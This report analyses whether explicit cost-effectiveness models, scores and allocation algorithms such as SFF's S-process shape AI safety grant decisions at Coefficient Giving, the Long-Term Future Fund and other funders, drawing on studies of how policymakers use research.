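# Do explicit models guide AI safety grantmaking, or justify it afterwards?

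## The funders, the kinds of model and what counts as influence

AI safety grantmaking is philanthropy that funds work to prevent harm, especially catastrophic harm, from advanced artificial intelligence. Grants go to technical researchers, policy institutes, training programmes and new organisations that often have no other income. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, puts the world total for 2017 at about $9 million. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million.

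Many of these funders have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where a dollar does the most good. Many are also longtermist, meaning they give great weight to effects on the far future and therefore to preventing human extinction. As one would expect given these views, they produce explicit models, which are written calculations or forecasts whose inputs and steps another person can inspect. People disagree about whether these models affect which grants are made, or whether staff decide on other grounds and use the models to justify their decisions afterwards.

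In an imagined case, a small team asks for $2 million to build tests that detect whether an AI system is hiding what it can do. The grant investigator, the staff member who examines the proposal and recommends for or against it, attaches a spreadsheet. She estimates a 20% chance that the team produces tests that work, and a 25% chance that the leading AI companies adopt them if they do. She guesses that adoption would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in ten thousand, or 100 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in that probability. The expected reduction is 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 microdooms for $2 million, or 2.5 per million dollars. The fund makes the grant because this exceeds its bar, the lowest expected value per dollar it will accept, which is 1 microdoom per million dollars.

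The presence of a spreadsheet in the grant file shows very little about whether the model influenced the decision. Suppose the investigator had guessed 20 microdooms instead of 100, which the evidence also allowed. The result would have dropped to 0.5 per million dollars, half the bar. If the fund would then have refused the grant, the model guided the decision, because a different output would have changed it. If the investigator would have raised another input until the grant passed, she was using the model to justify a conclusion she had already reached. If the fund would have made the grant anyway, on the grounds that such numbers are rough, the model neither guided the decision nor justified it.

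### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the AI company OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive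 for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $400M | over $1B | AI safety only, as 80,000 Hours gives it. Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025 come to about the same sum. |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Money that Longview gave or directed; possibly some outside AI. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation: the running total on its website rose from $89M to $266M in half a year, and doubling that rise gives about $350M. |
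| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | about $250M | AI safety and "resilience", including biosecurity. The 2026 figure is a guess from $130M in grants announced by the summer and a plan of at least $1B across all causes. |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | The 2026 figure comes from a job advertisement and may include other causes. |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | about $30M | 89 grants in 2025, most of them against extinction risk from AI. For 2026, the midpoint of an announced range of $20M to $40M. |
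| Long-Term Future Fund | no recent payout report | about $3M | A rough guess at the current yearly rate. Past payouts were higher. |

The numbers are of uneven quality, and a few dollars may appear twice where one funder passes money through another. Coefficient's 2026 figure needs particular care. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the organisation is on track to give $2 billion this year across all causes, roughly half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, as TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) relates. That leaves about $1 billion for AI safety, farm animal welfare, scientific research and everything else. Either AI safety takes nearly all of the remainder or one of the two figures is loose, so "over $1 billion" is probably best read as an upper estimate. (For comparison, the whole organisation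 directed just over $1 billion in 2025, by the account in Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).)

Although the OpenAI Foundation's figure is zero, Observer reports that it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025 under a programme for community organisations. In 2024 it made two small grants for AI safety, $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million to a fund at the Meridian Institute.

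The hypothetical $2 million is about 0.2% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety this year and two thirds of what the LTFF may spend in total. A week of modelling could make sense at one funder but not at the other.

### Expected value and three kinds of model

The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A $1 million grant that has a 10% chance of producing $50 million in benefits, and otherwise produces nothing, has an expected value of $5 million. That is higher than a certain benefit of $3 million, even though the grant will fail nine times in ten. Funders who accept this reasoning practise what Coefficient calls hits-based giving. They tolerate many failures because the benefits of a few large successes can exceed the cost of the whole portfolio.

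Cost-effectiveness estimates apply this arithmetic directly to a grant. Most are back-of-the-envelope calculations, or BOTECs, of the good done per dollar. The best-documented version comes from global health. In a glossary, Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that saves such a year for $100 has a return of 1,000 times its cost. The bar for funding in 2024 was slightly above 2,000 times, or roughly $50 for each year of healthy life. Dividing a project's total value by the bar gives the funder's willingness to pay, the most it should spend on the project. A programme that would save 40,000 years of healthy life is worth $4 billion on this scale, so the funder should pay at most $4 billion divided by 2,000, or $2 million.

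None of these methods carries over to AI safety unchanged. 80,000 Hours notes that Coefficient uses the 2,000-fold bar only in global health and wellbeing. A health estimate can draw on trials and death records, but the decisive input in the imagined spreadsheet is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate it. The multiplication is just as valid for AI safety, but an honest person could move the answer further by choosing different plausible inputs.

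Forecasts are a separate kind of model that produces a date or a probability rather than a grant amount. The most prominent in this field are timeline reports, which estimate when AI able to transform the economy or society will arrive. Others are much narrower, such as a 70% chance that a grantee reaches a milestone within a year. Some concern the funding itself. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion, TNW reports. Paying out 10% each year would add $37 billion in annual giving to all causes. Anyone can check the steps and dispute the inputs, and Ransohoff put annual giving near $100 billion if valuations double and payout rates rise. The forecast depended on the companies' stock market listings, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,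 mentions that Anthropic has since gone public. A forecast of this sort can't settle a grant decision without a further argument about what to do if the forecast is right, and that argument is often unwritten.

Funders can use numerical scores to rank unlike proposals quickly, though the units mean nothing outside the scoring system. Coefficient's staff have sorted grants against global catastrophic risks, the portfolio that includes AI, into five tiers, from tier 1 (the best) to tier 5 (the lowest that the organisation would still fund). This report counts a score as an explicit model if it comes from a written formula, such as one with weights for the team, the plan and the need for money, but not if an investigator picked it by feel, because no one else can then inspect the steps.

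### Four levels at which a model could act

A funder has to choose causes, set a budget for each, pick grants within that budget, and decide the size of each grant. Arguments about whether models matter often go wrong because one side is thinking of causes and the other of individual grants.

Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others spend) and tractability (how readily money produces progress). These criteria form a model only if one multiplies them as quantities, rather than using them as headings for a discussion. The organisation set budgets under a principle it called worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each ethical outlook that it finds highly plausible. This principle partly restrains models. A single expected-value calculation covering everything might well give the entire budget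 to longtermist causes, because the number of possible future people is so large, and diversification prevents that whatever the calculation's result.

A model can influence a funder's broad priorities but not its individual grants, or the reverse. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive within ten years might persuade a donor to quadruple a budget but not help them choose between two research teams that would both finish in time. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants, but a back-of-the-envelope calculation can still help with part of the problem, such as estimating how many people will attend a conference. That estimate could lead a funder to cut a conference grant from $300,000 to $200,000 without affecting the decision to support conferences.

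Other constraints can keep a funder from acting on a model it hasn't rejected. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says in the same guide that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually stay in an account for another year. When staff time is the limit, a funder whose model implies a larger budget can't spend more until it hires. Donors also set limits. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding some of Coefficient's smaller causes.

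### Four roles, and why two words are too few

At any of these levels, a model may change a decision, or change how people think without changing a particular decision. People may also use it to justify a decision they have already made, or ignore it. Scholars who study how governments use social research have worked with nearly the same list since the 1970s, under the names instrumental use, conceptual use, symbolic use and nonuse. The distinction is commonly associated with Carol Weiss, but Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, divide the credit among three scholars writing in 1977: Robert Rich separated instrumental from conceptual use in a study of federal officials, Weiss developed conceptual use under the name "enlightenment", and Karin Knorr added symbolic use.

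"Guides" describes instrumental use, which Weiss thought was rare. She argued in 1979 that a study can settle a policy question only if many conditions hold at once. According to AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, these include a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and don't conflict with strong interests. She found that most studies had no visible effect on policy.

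Conceptual use is slower and leaves fewer traces. Weiss later studied D.A.R.E., a programme in which American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, and discussed it in a guest lecture whose notes are in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. Randomized evaluations found that pupils who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. School districts kept it anyway, partly because they valued the contact between children and police. That alone would count as nonuse. But when Weiss and her colleagues interviewed officials in sixteen districts across four states, about eight years after the first negative results, many districts had cut the programme back or dropped it. Weiss attributed this partly to the slow spread of the evidence and partly to the fact that teenage drug use no longer seemed a crisis. A timeline report could influence a funder in the same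 way. No one would cite it in a grant file, but five years later every investigator would be asking whether a project can produce results soon enough.

Knorr describes two forms of symbolic use. An official may announce a study to appear to be acting, or may publicly cite data for a decision that rests on other grounds. This is close to "rationalizes", but that term concerns how someone chose the inputs, not what they do with the finding. An investigator who decides by instinct, then runs an honest calculation and attaches it for the donor's benefit, has used a model symbolically but has not rationalized the decision.

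The same evidence can also fall under more than one kind of use. Donald Pelz, whom Alkin and King quote, pointed out in 1978 that evidence is used instrumentally when it moves an official from option B to option A, conceptually when it strengthens an existing belief in B, and symbolically when it is shown to a legislative committee. The definition of "guides" adds a complication that Pelz did not raise. A spreadsheet that only confirms an investigator's first opinion may still have guided her, if a bad result would have changed her mind. A low rate of reversals is therefore weak evidence that models don't guide decisions.

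The same spreadsheet can also rationalize one person's choice and guide another's. This would happen if the investigator in the imagined case did push her inputs upward and the committee that approves grants, unaware of this, would have turned down anything below the bar. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* also includes "imposed" use, in which people consult research because their organisation requires it. Similarly, a spreadsheet may be in the file because the template includes a field for one.

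Surveys have tried to count these uses, with mixed results. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* reports that staff in the agencies it covers used research mainly for conceptual purposes, and more often instrumentally than symbolically, whereas earlier work had found the opposite order. Self-reports probably flatter the respondents, since people who use research symbolically may not admit it or know it, as *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the impact of research, points out. Respondents can also underreport their use of research. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing about the good research behind it.

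Some of the obstacles that keep governments from using research are weaker at a private funder. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, blamed much of the neglect of research on dispersed authority, because many groups bargain over a programme and each uses studies to argue for its own side. A grant usually has an investigator, a superior who approves it and a donor, who all want roughly the same thing. For that reason alone, one might expect more instrumental use of research at Coefficient or Longview than in Congress. But instrumental use also depends on clear and well-supported findings, which AI safety lacks.

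Weiss also said that many decisions happen without a moment of choice: small steps close off some options, someone hires a person with particular interests, and in retrospect a line of action looks like a decision. This fits AI safety grantmaking well, because grantmakers look for founders, suggest projects and help to shape plans as well as judging proposals. 80,000 Hours describes how Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships in the field had a strong record and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, until then a research group, start one. The institute had considered the idea before, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Grantmakers could estimate cost-effectiveness carefully and honestly when approving such a grant, and the estimate could even be decisive on paper, but by then most of the alternatives would no longer be under consideration.

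## How Coefficient Giving decides on AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving's investigators find most of its grantees themselves, rather than through applications. An investigator judges a project worth the organisation's attention before anyone senior looks at it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the stages that follow. None of them requires a cost-effectiveness estimate, although an investigator may write one.

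### From first contact to approval

Suppose the team from the earlier example, which wants $2 million to build tests for hidden AI capabilities, approaches Coefficient under the process that Coefficient described in early 2026. The investigator talks with the team and, if she wants to go on, writes a short note for her manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient calls that person's agreement "strong interest". It doesn't commit anyone to a grant, but it lets senior staff raise doubts before the team spends time on paperwork. Investigators can skip this step for renewals of about the same size, proposals that arrive through an open call, and "discretionary" grants, which certain senior staff recommend from a small pool without the usual approval.

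The investigation normally takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the team's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the team would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the team would do with a budget above or below $2 million. Former Coefficient grantmakers describe changing proposals at this stage, for instance by asking for a bigger budget for one part of the work or by making the second half of the money depend on milestones.

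She then expands her note into a fuller write-up and sends it to her manager and senior leadership, who discuss it with her and decide, often within two weeks. Their decision is effectively final. Coefficient then recommends the grant to a funder, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and more than 99.5% of recommended grants are paid. Her manager and senior leadership therefore learn about the team mainly from someone who already favours the grant. Former grantmakers say that a big part of the job is arguing for good proposals to superiors who have no time to investigate them. If the write-up contains an estimate, it is used both to analyse the grant and to argue for it.

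Coefficient deliberately relies on the investigator's judgment. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an early account by Toner, who then managed the grantmaking process, explains that the organisation compared whole causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but thought that doing the same for every grant would be "unnecessarily unwieldy and time-consuming". It preferred to find people who knew a field thoroughly and trust them, partly so that it could make grants even when the evidence for them was hard to demonstrate.

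A March 2017 update quantified this trust with what the organisation called the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% didn't have to meet either condition, but still had to pass some basic checks.

Under such a rule, an investigator has less need to persuade anyone with an estimate, because her superiors can skip detailed review of up to half of her portfolio. This also makes them less likely to notice if she inflates an input. Coefficient's current description still includes discretionary grants but omits the rest of the rule, so it is hard to know how much latitude investigators have today.

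### Where an estimate can enter

*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) gives the fullest account of how staff investigate a grant. It adapts the organisation's internal guidance for programme officers. Staff ask what gap the grant would fill, who would lead the work, whether this is the right grantee, and whether Coefficient is the right funder. They ask how large the grant should be, how long it should last and how cost-effective it looks. They also ask how it could achieve nothing and how they will evaluate it later. These questions weren't in the standard template, and investigators didn't have to answer each one for every grant.

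Levine writes that investigators "sometimes" include a BOTEC, which for longtermist grants focuses on how much the grant might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Levine's "sometimes" is the most direct published evidence of how often investigators made such estimates, but it is seven years old and covers all of the organisation's causes, including global health, which is much better suited to numerical estimates. In a more recent brochure for donors, *Custom grant portfolios*, Coefficient Giving promised to vet grants with "both quantitative models and qualitative assessments". The brochure also covers every cause, and its purpose is to attract donors.

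Levine also describes ways to judge value without a calculation. When a group proposes a service such as training, staff ask the organisations that would use it whether they would rather have the money. If three research institutes would each rather have $100,000 than see $300,000 spent on a course for their staff, the course is probably worth less than it costs. Staff also ask applicants what they would do with twice the sum they requested, and Levine says the answer often leads to a much better grant.

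The investigator also sets out the best argument that the grant will achieve nothing and explains why it doesn't persuade her. The guidance encourages her to make quantified predictions, which the organisation tracks internally and uses when it considers renewing the grant. For the imagined team, she might give a 70% chance that it publishes a working test within eighteen months. This prediction could guide the renewal more easily than a BOTEC could guide the first grant, because the organisation would know by then whether it had come true. The result would still give no information about whether a working test lowers the risk of catastrophe.

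Expected-value reasoning can also affect which kinds of projects investigators look for. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) gives an example with invented numbers. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same chance of creating 100 units of benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. The risk of harm makes the second grant half as cost-effective as the first, even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm.

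The AI governance team took this seriously because it often couldn't tell whether a goal would help or hurt. For example, tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The team therefore gave much of its money to building up the field and to research that could settle such questions, and backed specific goals only where it had come to think they would help. It didn't base any decisions on the numbers in the example, but the reasoning behind them plausibly shaped the portfolio, much as research "enlightened" the officials Weiss studied.

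Staff now seem to apply explicit frameworks at a lower level than Toner described. The technical AI safety team takes on junior fellows through MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The possible tasks in MATS's listing for these places, *Coefficient Giving*, include write-ups on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects that the team might help to create. Coefficient once reserved that comparison for whole causes. It is unclear from the listing whether these write-ups contain numbers or only headings.

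### The criteria for AI governance proposals

Until January 2026 Coefficient also ran an open call for work on AI governance. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, which Coefficient suggested should take them no more than an hour. Those who passed filled in a full proposal, and an investigator then took up the promising ones. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six considerations:

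| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Whether the project has a plausible strategy for making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether the planned activities fit it |
| Track record | Whether the applicant has managed similar projects successfully or shows other signs of promise |
| Strategic judgment | Whether the applicant decides well under uncertainty or time pressure, pays attention to the size of effects, and practises reasoning transparency (letting readers see what supports each claim and how confident the author is) |
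| Project risks | Whether the applicant has identified the main ways the project could fail or do harm, and put them in a sensible order |
| Cost-effectiveness | Whether the budget is reasonable for the goals and activities, counting costs to others such as evaluators' time |
| Scale | For first grants, a usual preference for $200,000 to $2 million a year over one or two years |

Coefficient says that it evaluates applications "holistically" and that its list of six criteria is not exhaustive. The criteria have no weights, so two reviewers could rate a proposal the same on every criterion and still disagree about whether to fund it. The list is therefore an aid to judgment rather than an explicit model.

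"Cost-effectiveness" also has a narrower meaning here than in a BOTEC. Reviewers consider whether the budget suits the planned work, so a well-priced project could meet this criterion even if it had a negligible effect on risk. They would have to notice that problem when assessing theory of change, but the published criterion there is whether the strategy is plausible, not how much it would achieve. In the first stage, reviewers focus mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment, so they give the budget little attention until an applicant has passed.

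The call had no quota. Coefficient intended to fund whatever seemed to be above its "general funding bar" for the programme, but a reviewer can apply that standard only if they know where the bar is. Coefficient's most recent detailed account of how it set a bar for its longtermist grants dated from 2023.

### Resetting the longtermist bar after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major longtermist donors, collapsed in November 2022. Shares in Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's fortune, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had a growing number of applicants, and less money was available to them. It paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its bar for funding. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Karnofsky (2023) described how he and his colleagues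 set the new bar.

Staff began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with a number that FTX's funders had made. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders' judgment. A grant was to rank above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant, because the first million dollars might do far more good than the next. The rankers used rough quantitative estimates of impact, their intuitions and other considerations, and Karnofsky doesn't say how much each counted.

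The budget came from a separate calculation. Karnofsky's group assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30% to 50% of all Open Philanthropy's available money. It then looked for a rate of spending that could roughly double before the capital was on course to run out within 20 years. At a real return of 5% a year, a funder that spends 8% of its initial capital each year will run out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will run out in about 50.

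They then divided the ranked list into the tiers described earlier and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. With what Karnofsky calls "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund tier 4 and better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate. About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still have qualified.

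The ranking therefore rested mainly on staff ratings, with some calculation. A model is more likely to have guided the decision about how much to spend. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and if it had shown that the capital would last only ten years at the chosen rate, the group would presumably have stopped at tier 3. But the calculation gave a range of acceptable budgets, and the group chose a point within it by intuition.

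Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, the funder should estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including future ones, and make any grant that beats the worst it would otherwise fund. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results had never convinced him enough to depart from what he would have done by more informal methods. He thought that doing it well enough to affect decisions would take much more time, which staff could better spend finding and evaluating grants. This is unusually direct testimony, from the person then in charge, that formal value-per-dollar models had not guided the organisation's longtermist giving up to that point. He didn't call the approach hopeless, and he objected partly to the time it required, which may have changed since.

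The exercise produced a bar made up of examples. An investigator was supposed to know some low-end tier 4 grants well enough to tell whether a new proposal offered at least as good value for money. Karnofsky said this was why he could give little public detail about the bar. Several grantees replied that they would be happy to have their own tiers published, but some readers objected that people would misread the tiers as verdicts on whole organisations.

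### Faster approvals in 2026

Coefficient has since increased its spending and sped up its grantmaking. In September 2026, the head of its AI and biosecurity work announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. Staff have also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. The technical AI safety team had already changed its approval process for a call for proposals in 2025, Berger wrote, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

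The announcement's example of a fast grant is one to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Twelve days after first talking with him, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million. Under the usual timetable, the investigation alone would have taken at least a month.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Resolution began in June 2026 and announced the money in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). By August it had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, so the grant comes to more than $5 million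 per person. Much of it is presumably for computing power and future hires, since Resolution argues that its work needs a large staff and a lot of computing power. The AI governance call, which was for a different kind of work, would normally have started a new grantee on at most $2 million a year for two years, one-fortieth of Resolution's grant.

In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of its commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a forecasting and data group, will get $68 million over three. Part of the $1 billion or more Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 will therefore pay for work in later years.

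The announcement doesn't mention cost-effectiveness estimates, so it isn't evidence that investigators make fewer of them. A BOTEC would fit easily into 12 days, since the arithmetic in the imagined spreadsheet takes minutes. It takes weeks to find support for the inputs, for instance by asking AI companies whether they would really adopt the tests. Berger reports that staff have begun to share tools for the AI model Claude that help with grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. A faster process could therefore produce more estimates than before, each with less evidence behind it.

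When an investigator has to convince only one other person to approve a grant, who may know the field well, she has less reason to include numbers just to impress. But if she does include them, fewer people can question where a figure like 25% came from.

A grantmaker can reasonably skip the model when a grant is clearly above the bar. If a project looks 20 times better than it needs to be, it would still clear the bar if that estimate were ten times too high, so more careful work wouldn't change the decision. But the first impression has to be accurate to within that factor. In the imagined case, replacing one guess with an equally plausible one put the grant below the bar.

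The argument is also weaker for deciding how much to give. A new organisation's first $20 million may be an obvious choice and its eighth $20 million a doubtful one, which is why Karnofsky's colleagues sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. Extra modelling would take the least time, relative to the money at stake, on large grants like this. If a new grantmaker moves $30 million in a year, as Muehlhauser expects, each week she spends on a model delays about $600,000 in other grants. That would make no sense for a $500,000 grant, but for a $160 million grant it would be worthwhile if the model improved the use of the money by as little as 0.4%, even if the delayed grants were lost altogether.

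Berger wants staff to spend less of their attention on comparisons at the margin. Coefficient has traditionally tried to equalise the value of the last dollar across its funds, which requires at least a rough idea of what that dollar achieves. He argues that many of its best grants were far above the bar once someone had recruited a founder or helped to start an organisation. On this view, the important choice is which organisations ought to exist, and a model could help with it only by informing strategy before there is a proposal to assess. The AI strategy researchers Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who did that kind of work, left Coefficient in 2025. Berger calls rebuilding an AI research team to inform its grantmaking "a potential priority" for 2026.

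## How the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview decide

At Coefficient, an estimate is one part of a write-up, and senior staff decide how much weight to give it. Two smaller funders use numbers more directly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) approves or rejects applications based on their average score, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses an algorithm to convert its evaluators' numbers into dollar amounts. But those numbers mostly record people's judgments, which may or may not rest on a calculation. Longview Philanthropy's staff attach numerical forecasts to the grants they recommend to donors.

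### Scores and thresholds at the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) handles many small requests. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million in total, or roughly $35,000 each. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund's August 2023 post for donors, explains the procedure. A principal investigator weighs an application's possible benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers may then add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared.

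The post includes fictional grants blended from real applications. In one, a recent master's graduate in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. If the principal investigator scored this 3.2 and two colleagues gave it 3.0 and 1.9, the average would be 2.7. That would have been enough for funding in June 2023 but not in August. If the colleague who gave it 1.9 had been too busy to score it, the average would have been 3.1, and the application would have passed in August too.

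The threshold had risen because donations were unusually low and applications had become more numerous and better. To show donors what their money would buy, the fund ranked six months of applications by average score and added up the costs from the top. A budget of roughly $5 million corresponded to the 2.5 threshold, and $7.5 million to the old threshold of 2.0. The threshold therefore mainly reflects how much money the fund has relative to the applications it receives. The managers think a proposal that clears it is better than those they turn down, but it could still do a great deal of good or rather little. The one fixed limit is that the fund won't support work it expects to do net harm, however much money it has.

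Nor are the scores estimates of value per dollar. Managers generally try to judge how likely a grant is to reach the threshold, so they score clear cases loosely and take more care near the line. A grant with a score of 4 isn't supposed to be twice as good as one with a score of 2. This comes close to voting. A manager who has already decided that an applicant should get the money can express that view with any number comfortably above 2.9. Anyone can check the averaging, but a score that a manager picked by feel still isn't an explicit model. (Critics who want funders to adopt written rubrics object to exactly this.)

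Averaging may also protect less against individual error than one would hope. At the ARM Fund, a separate fund for reducing AI risk that uses the same scale, other managers can read the principal investigator's assessment before they add their scores, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The scores therefore aren't independent, and if the investigator has misjudged an applicant, colleagues who rely on her assessment may repeat the mistake.

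Some of the LTFF's scores rest on calculations. When a donor asked how many evaluations involved a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC), one of the fund's managers guessed that colleagues made explicit ones for 5% to 20% of grants, but didn't claim to have a good sense of the figure. At that rate, between 13 and 53 of the 263 grants above would have had one. Each investigator decides whether to make a BOTEC.

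Even if the guess is right, calculation could matter more at the fund than it suggests. Managers often receive several similar applications, and one manager had made BOTECs for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers and websites, then applied rough rules to individual cases. One such calculation could influence dozens of grants without appearing in any of their files. Another manager more often compares an application with a grant that is only just worth making. If the new grant costs three times as much, the manager asks whether three of the borderline grants would do more good. This is cost-effectiveness reasoning, but much of it isn't written down, so nobody else can check it.

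The threshold of 2.9 is three years old and shouldn't be taken as the current one. The Long-Term Future Fund published new fictionalised cases on either side of its funding threshold in November 2024, so it was still funding down to a threshold then. If the fund now pays out about $3 million a year, or $1.5 million every six months, that budget would have meant a threshold above 2.5, and perhaps above 2.9, with the applicants of 2023. This is only a rough indication, because the applicants have presumably changed since.

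### The S-process

SFF distributes most of its money through the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Its evaluators, called recommenders, state how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation (its marginal value) and how quickly that value declines as the organisation receives more. For example, a small group might spend its first $100,000 on its only researcher and its fifth on an office it could do without.

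Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to divide between two organisations. She thinks the first dollar to organisation X is worth 1.0, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For organisation Y, the value starts at 0.6 and falls to zero at $300,000. If x and y are the amounts given so far, in thousands of dollars, the next dollar is worth:

- at X: 1 − x/200
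- at Y: 0.6 × (1 − y/300)

The algorithm gives each dollar to the organisation where it is worth most. X gets the first $80,000, after which its next dollar is worth 0.6, the same as Y's first. The algorithm then splits the remaining $120,000 so that the next dollar is always worth the same at both. Setting 1 − x/200 equal to 0.6 × (1 − y/300), with x + y = 200, gives about $114,000 for X and $86,000 for Y. The last dollar to each is worth about 0.43, so moving money from one to the other wouldn't improve the result.

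The grant amounts follow mechanically from the recommender's initial judgments, so changing those judgments can change the amounts substantially. If she had valued Y's first dollar at 0.8 instead of 0.6, Y would get about $104,000 and X about $96,000. Her estimate of the point at which money stops being useful can matter even more. If X had made a plausible case for spending $400,000, and she had extended its line to reach zero there, X would get about $178,000 and Y $22,000.

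This gave applicants a reason to ask for a lot. In the 2021 round, recommenders set three numbers for each organisation: the value of its first dollar, the largest useful amount, and how sharply the value curved between them. The default was a straight line. A recommender who thought an organisation needed exactly $200,000 would usually give it less if she ended the line there, so she might extend the line, choosing the input to get closer to the grant she already had in mind.

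### Combining the recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says its algorithm takes turns distributing money on behalf of each recommender, following that person's own priorities, so the recommenders don't have to agree. In 2021 each turn allocated $1,000. The algorithm compares a recommender's values only with her other values, so multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change the allocation. The LTFF's average, by contrast, works only if a score of 3 means roughly the same to every manager.

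Taking turns favours organisations with one strong supporter. Suppose the recommender above controls $100,000 and a second recommender controls another $100,000. The second sees no value in funding X or Y, but he values the first dollar to organisation Z at 0.5, falling to zero at $250,000. Z gets his entire $100,000. If the software instead took a simple average of the two recommenders' values and used it to allocate the whole $200,000, Z would get only about $21,000. SFF prefers taking turns because it wants to fund work that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others aren't.

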